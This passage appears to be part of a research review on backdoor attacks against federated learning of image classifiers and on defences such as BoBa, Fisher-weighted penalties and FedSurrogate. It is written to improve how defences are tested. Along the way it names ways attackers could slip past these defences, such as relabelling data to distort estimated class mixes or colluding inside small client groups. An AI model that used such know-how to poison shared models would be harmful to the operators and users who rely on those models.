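Many defences compare the clients' updates and remove or down-weight the unusual ones. This works best when honest clients have similar data. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) explains that differences in clients' data make honest updates vary in direction and size, so the server can't tell whether an unusual update comes from unusual data or from a backdoor.

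A simple model, not taken from the literature, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the global mix is balanced, and the gradients for different classes have the same length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between a client's update and the average honest update (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles) is then

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_j q_j p_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\chi^2}}$$

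where $q_j$ and $p_j$ are the client's and the global class shares. An honest client with all ten digits in equal amounts has a similarity of 1. With five digits it has 0.71, and with two it has 0.45.

If the triggered images count as an eleventh direction, an attacker with a perfectly balanced set of digits and a trigger on a quarter of them has a similarity of 0.69, almost the same as that of the honest client with five digits. A server that sets its threshold low enough to keep honest clients with two digits also keeps this attacker.

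Zawad and colleagues found the same problem. They compared the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous global model. As heterogeneity rose, honest clients became less similar to the global model, and some could end up further from it than the malicious clients. The result held when they used Gaussian sampling to split the data. However, they show it only in box plots, and they compared whole weights instead of updates. Models that start from the same weights have much in common whatever data they train on, so comparing updates might separate the clients better.

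Filtering updates can make a backdoor attack more successful. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of combining updates against four attacks on three image datasets. One of these methods, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attack success rate was higher under Krum than under plain averaging in nine of the twelve tests, and averaged 62% compared with 49%. When honest updates are scattered, the one Krum keeps may well come from an attacker.

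CONTRA, another of the six, was built for heterogeneous data and makes the opposite assumption, that malicious updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. Its average ASR was 30%, lower than with plain averaging but still far from safe. Its ordinary accuracy was also as low as 47% in one CIFAR-10 test, compared with 68% for plain averaging.

### Inferring each client's class mix

Wang, Shi and colleagues propose BoBa, a defence that compares each client only with others that have similar data. The server has no access to the clients' class mixes, so it estimates them from the updates.

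The method uses the last layer of the network, which turns features into class scores. If the model gives class $l$ a probability of $p_l$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is $p_l - y_l$, where $y_l$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. It is negative only for the correct class. The server adds up the reversed gradients for each class:

$$u_l = \sum_{\text{examples}} (y_l - p_l)\, o$$

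Here $o$ is the sum of the features entering the last layer, which can't be negative in the networks the method is designed for. A large $u_l$ suggests that the client has many examples of class $l$. The server turns these values into a yes-or-no answer for each class.

It then forms one group per class from clients with enough examples of that class. Each client belongs to about the same number of groups. Within a group, the server counts how often each client is among the nearest neighbours of the others and gives clients with higher counts more weight in the average. It also discards clients whose trust score in the previous round was below the median.

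The tests had 50 clients, five of them malicious, with ten clients picked per round. BoBa's ASR was between 0 and 0.9% in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset, and its ordinary accuracy was about the same as with plain averaging or slightly better. The ASR of below 0.1% given in the abstract doesn't hold for every test, but the difference is a few of the 500 test images.

How much the clients' data differed matters more. In the default setting, 60% of the data is spread evenly. The rest is sorted by class and cut into 1,000 blocks, of which each client gets 20. If the server assigns these blocks at random, as in the split by McMahan and colleagues, the expected chi-squared distance between a client and the global mix is about 0.07, less than at a Dirichlet parameter of 5. Even with no evenly spread data, it would be about 0.44, roughly half the distance at a parameter of 1. If each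 client instead gets 20 consecutive blocks, the default distance is about 1.4. The paper doesn't specify how the blocks are assigned, but it says clients get between one and ten classes from them, which fits random assignment better.

Wang, Shi and colleagues report perfect estimates of the class mixes at their default level of heterogeneity and above. At a lower level, 89–96% of the yes-or-no answers were right, depending on the dataset. Mistakes probably matter less at that level because the clients' data are more alike. The ASR stayed low across levels of heterogeneity and when the server had no clean images of its own.

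BoBa has several limits as a defence against an attacker that chooses its data:

- The ASR stays low only while fewer than about 30% of clients are malicious.
- Relabelled examples can distort the estimated mix. An attacker that labels half of its digits as 7 looks like a client with many sevens, so the server compares it with the wrong peers.
- Groups are small. With ten clients per round and each client in half of the groups, a group has about five members, and three malicious clients with the same rare class would be the majority.
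- The server needs to see individual updates, so the method doesn't work with secure aggregation. It also reveals which classes each client has, for example which diseases a hospital treats.

The paper's adaptive test uses an attacker that misleads the server into treating it as a client with enough data for every class. This gained the attacker no influence because BoBa limits the number of groups per client. The paper doesn't include a harder test, in which the attacker specialises in one class.

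Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, go further and reconstruct example inputs from each client's update. They found that honest clients' reconstructed data stayed similar from round to round, while malicious clients' data changed irregularly. They study only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attacker could train on the same patched digits in every round, and its data might look as stable as an honest client's. Reconstructing clients' data also undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

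### Rewarding data that resemble a reference set

Huang, Ye and colleagues compare how important each model parameter is for a client's own data and for a small, clean reference set on the server, instead of trying to sort clients into honest and malicious ones. They measure importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label. For parameter $v$ of client $k$, let $H_{k,v}$ be the absolute difference between the two importance values.

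Each client then trains with a penalty on changes to parameters with a large difference:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_v H_{k,v}\,\bigl(w_{k,v}^{t} - w_{k,v}^{t-1}\bigr)^2$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $w_{k,v}^{t}$ is the parameter's value in round $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server also gives less weight to clients whose total difference is large.

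The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The ASR values are converted from the paper's "backdoor failure rate". The test images seem to include the target class, so a model without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%.

| Method | ASR, 30% malicious | ASR, 50% malicious | Ordinary accuracy, 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher method | 12% | 29% | 63% / 59% |
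| DnC, which filters outliers | 10% | 89% | 61% / 51% |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with one trained on server data | 9% | 53% | 56% / 50% |
| Training the averaged model on server data | 60% | 67% | 64% / 61% |

The Fisher method's main advantage appears when half of the clients are malicious. When 30% are malicious, DnC does about as well. The 50% results are not fully consistent. On MNIST, the main comparison implies an ASR of 44%, while a test of different penalty strengths implies about 20% for what appears to be the same setting.

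A bigger weakness is that malicious clients have to apply the penalty to themselves, and Huang, Ye and colleagues admit that the method fails if those clients refuse. When the researchers tested the parts separately, most of the protection came from this penalty, which an attacker can ignore. With only the server's weighting, the ASR was 98% on MNIST, 92% on Fashion-MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10. With only the clients' penalty, it was 12%, 12% and 30%. They did not test a mix of honest clients that apply the penalty and attackers that don't.

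The server's weighting has little effect, which is unsurprising if the weighting function is logistic, as the notation suggests. The client with the most unusual data would then still get more than half the weight of the client with the most typical data.

The weighting also changes the incentives for choosing data. It gives more influence to clients whose data resemble the reference set, including an attacker with a well-matched class mix, and less to an honest hospital with rare diseases. Experiments by Zawad and colleagues suggest that a good match already strengthens a backdoor, so a defence that rewards a good match could add to the attacker's advantage.

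### Proposals from 2026

More recent defences are designed to reduce the harm to honest clients with unusual data. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing defences wrongly flag many honest clients when data varies realistically between clients, which lowers accuracy even when the server catches the attackers. Their defence gives suspected clients a second check. If the server still considers an update malicious, it replaces that update with a scaled-down one from a similar honest client.

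This should reduce the harm from wrongly rejecting a client. If the server rejects a client with many 3s and 8s, an update from another client with those digits can replace the rejected one. But the clients most likely to look suspicious are those with data no other client has, and their updates may have no good substitute.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* adds a term to honest clients' local training that makes their updates more alike in direction and size, so that malicious ones stand out. Aligned honest updates may also oppose a backdoor more effectively than scattered ones. However, the attacker controls its own training, and the paper describes existing attacks that align malicious updates with past changes to the global model. A useful test would therefore have to include such attackers, with both typical and unusual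 class mixes.

### Training settings of honest clients

A server can also weaken backdoors without looking for attackers. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, reviewed 15 attack papers and found that researchers choose honest clients' training settings with little justification. In the original code for A3FL, for example, the honest clients' learning rate drops sharply just as the attack begins, so their updates do less to counter it. Using a constant rate instead lowered the ASR after the attack by about 42%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%.

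They then searched for settings that work well against four attacks. They recommend settings that include a higher learning rate, smaller batches and ten passes over the local data per round instead of the usual two. The simulated system had 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and ten clients were picked per round. The attackers knew the honest clients' settings and adjusted their own. The table gives the highest ASR any of these adaptive attackers achieved on CIFAR-10 without any other defence.

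| Attack | During the attack: original settings | Recommended settings | After the attack: original settings | Recommended settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 96% | 85% | 75% | 23% |
| Chameleon | 72% | 12% | 40% | 10% |
| FCBA | 53% | 5% | 36% | 10% |
| DarkFed | 22% | 17% | 10% | 10% |

Here too, a score of about 10% means no backdoor. Better training by honest clients did more to remove backdoors than to prevent them. A3FL still worked on most images during the attack, but its ASR stayed above 50% for at most 14 rounds afterwards, compared with 1,000 under the original settings.

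Under the recommended settings, the result for FCBA looks better than it is because the attack wrecked the model instead of planting a backdoor. The model's ordinary accuracy during the attack was only about 12%. The operator would notice this, but the model would be useless in the meantime.

DarkFed is the most relevant attack to the question of which data an attacker needs, because its clients have no task data. The DarkFed paper reported an ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10 with traffic signs as training data, while Lachnit and Karame found 22% with the original settings in a system with half the share of malicious clients. They also corrected an averaging error that had divided the sum of the updates by the number of all clients instead of the number picked. With 20 of 100 clients per round, that error would make every change to the global model a fifth of its correct size, including the honest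 changes that could erase a backdoor. DarkFed did better in another test, where its best ASR must have been at least 67%, because it fell by 67 percentage points when honest clients used smaller batches. Unrelated data can therefore work, but less reliably than the original results suggested.

Lachnit and Karame's settings require 3.3 times as many local passes over a selected client's data to reach 80% accuracy. The model gets there in 164 rounds instead of 247, but each round has ten local passes instead of two, so the total rises from 494 to 1,640. Lachnit and Karame claim that the settings add little or no computation because the model needs fewer rounds, but the extra passes could be a real burden on phones.

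The experiments also cover only mild heterogeneity, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, and don't vary the attacker's class mix. More local training could be a problem when clients' data differ greatly, since the model of a client with only 3s and 8s has more time to drift towards those digits. On the other hand, the honest clients in Zawad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments took only about eight training steps per round, compared with about 160 under the recommended settings. Nobody has tested whether the attacker's class mix still makes a large difference when honest clients take about 160 steps.

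### What a defender's test should vary and report

None of these tests measures how a defence's performance varies with the attacker's data. To measure this, a tester should keep the honest clients' data fixed and change only the malicious clients' class mix. The following mixes would suit a task with ten balanced classes.

| Attacker's class mix | Chi-squared distance | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|
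| Equal amounts of all ten | 0 | none |
| Five classes at 18% each, five at 2% | 0.64 | none |
| Equal amounts of six classes | 0.67 | four |
| One class at 70%, nine at 3.3% each | 4.0 | none |
| Equal amounts of two classes | 4.0 | eight |

The second and third mixes are the pair suggested earlier for separating the effects of missing classes and distance, and the last two are a similar pair at a larger distance. The target class should be missing or rare in all the skewed mixes, so that every attacker has enough images to relabel. Each skewed mix needs several versions with different classes, because a model may learn something different from 3s and 8s than from 1s and 7s. The mix in the first row has only one possible version, so six versions of each of the other four would give 25 mixes.

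The number of attackers, the number of poisoned examples and the rounds in which malicious clients take part need to stay constant across these mixes. Otherwise, a change in the number of attackers could hide the effect of the data. Lian and colleagues separated the number of attackers from trigger splitting for a similar reason. The tester can repeat the set with different shares of malicious clients, such as 1% and 10%. All malicious clients in a run should use the same mix, so that adding clients doesn't also add new classes.

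The mean ASR isn't enough to judge a defence because it can hide the mixes that still work well for the attacker. If a defence holds the ASR to 10% for 20 mixes but lets it reach 90% for the other five, the mean is 26%, which looks like moderate protection against every mix. An attacker may have one of the five dangerous mixes by luck, or collect data until it does. Testing more mixes makes it less likely that an experiment will miss the dangerous ones. If a tenth of all possible mixes are dangerous, a test of five random mixes has a 41% chance of including at least one, while a test of 25 has a 93% chance.

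The worst result also needs checking, because the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of three percentage points and all 25 mixes were equally dangerous, the highest score would still be about six points above the mean on average. Rerunning the worst few mixes with new random seeds would show whether they really are worse.

Several other figures belong next to the ASR:

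- *ASR by source class*, separately for classes the attacker had and classes it lacked.
- *ASR of the same trigger on a model without poisoning*, since some triggers work without a backdoor.
- *Ordinary accuracy*, reported separately. Huang, Ye and colleagues average it with the backdoor failure rate, and a useless model that gives the same wrong answer to every triggered image scores 55 out of 100 on this measure, more than the 49 for an undefended CIFAR-10 model.
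- *The share of honest clients that the defence rejects or down-weights*, grouped by how unusual their data are.

If the defence uses a reference set on the server, experiments should vary that set's class mix too. A defence that works with a perfect sample of the global distribution might fail when the reference set lacks the same classes as the attacker's data does.
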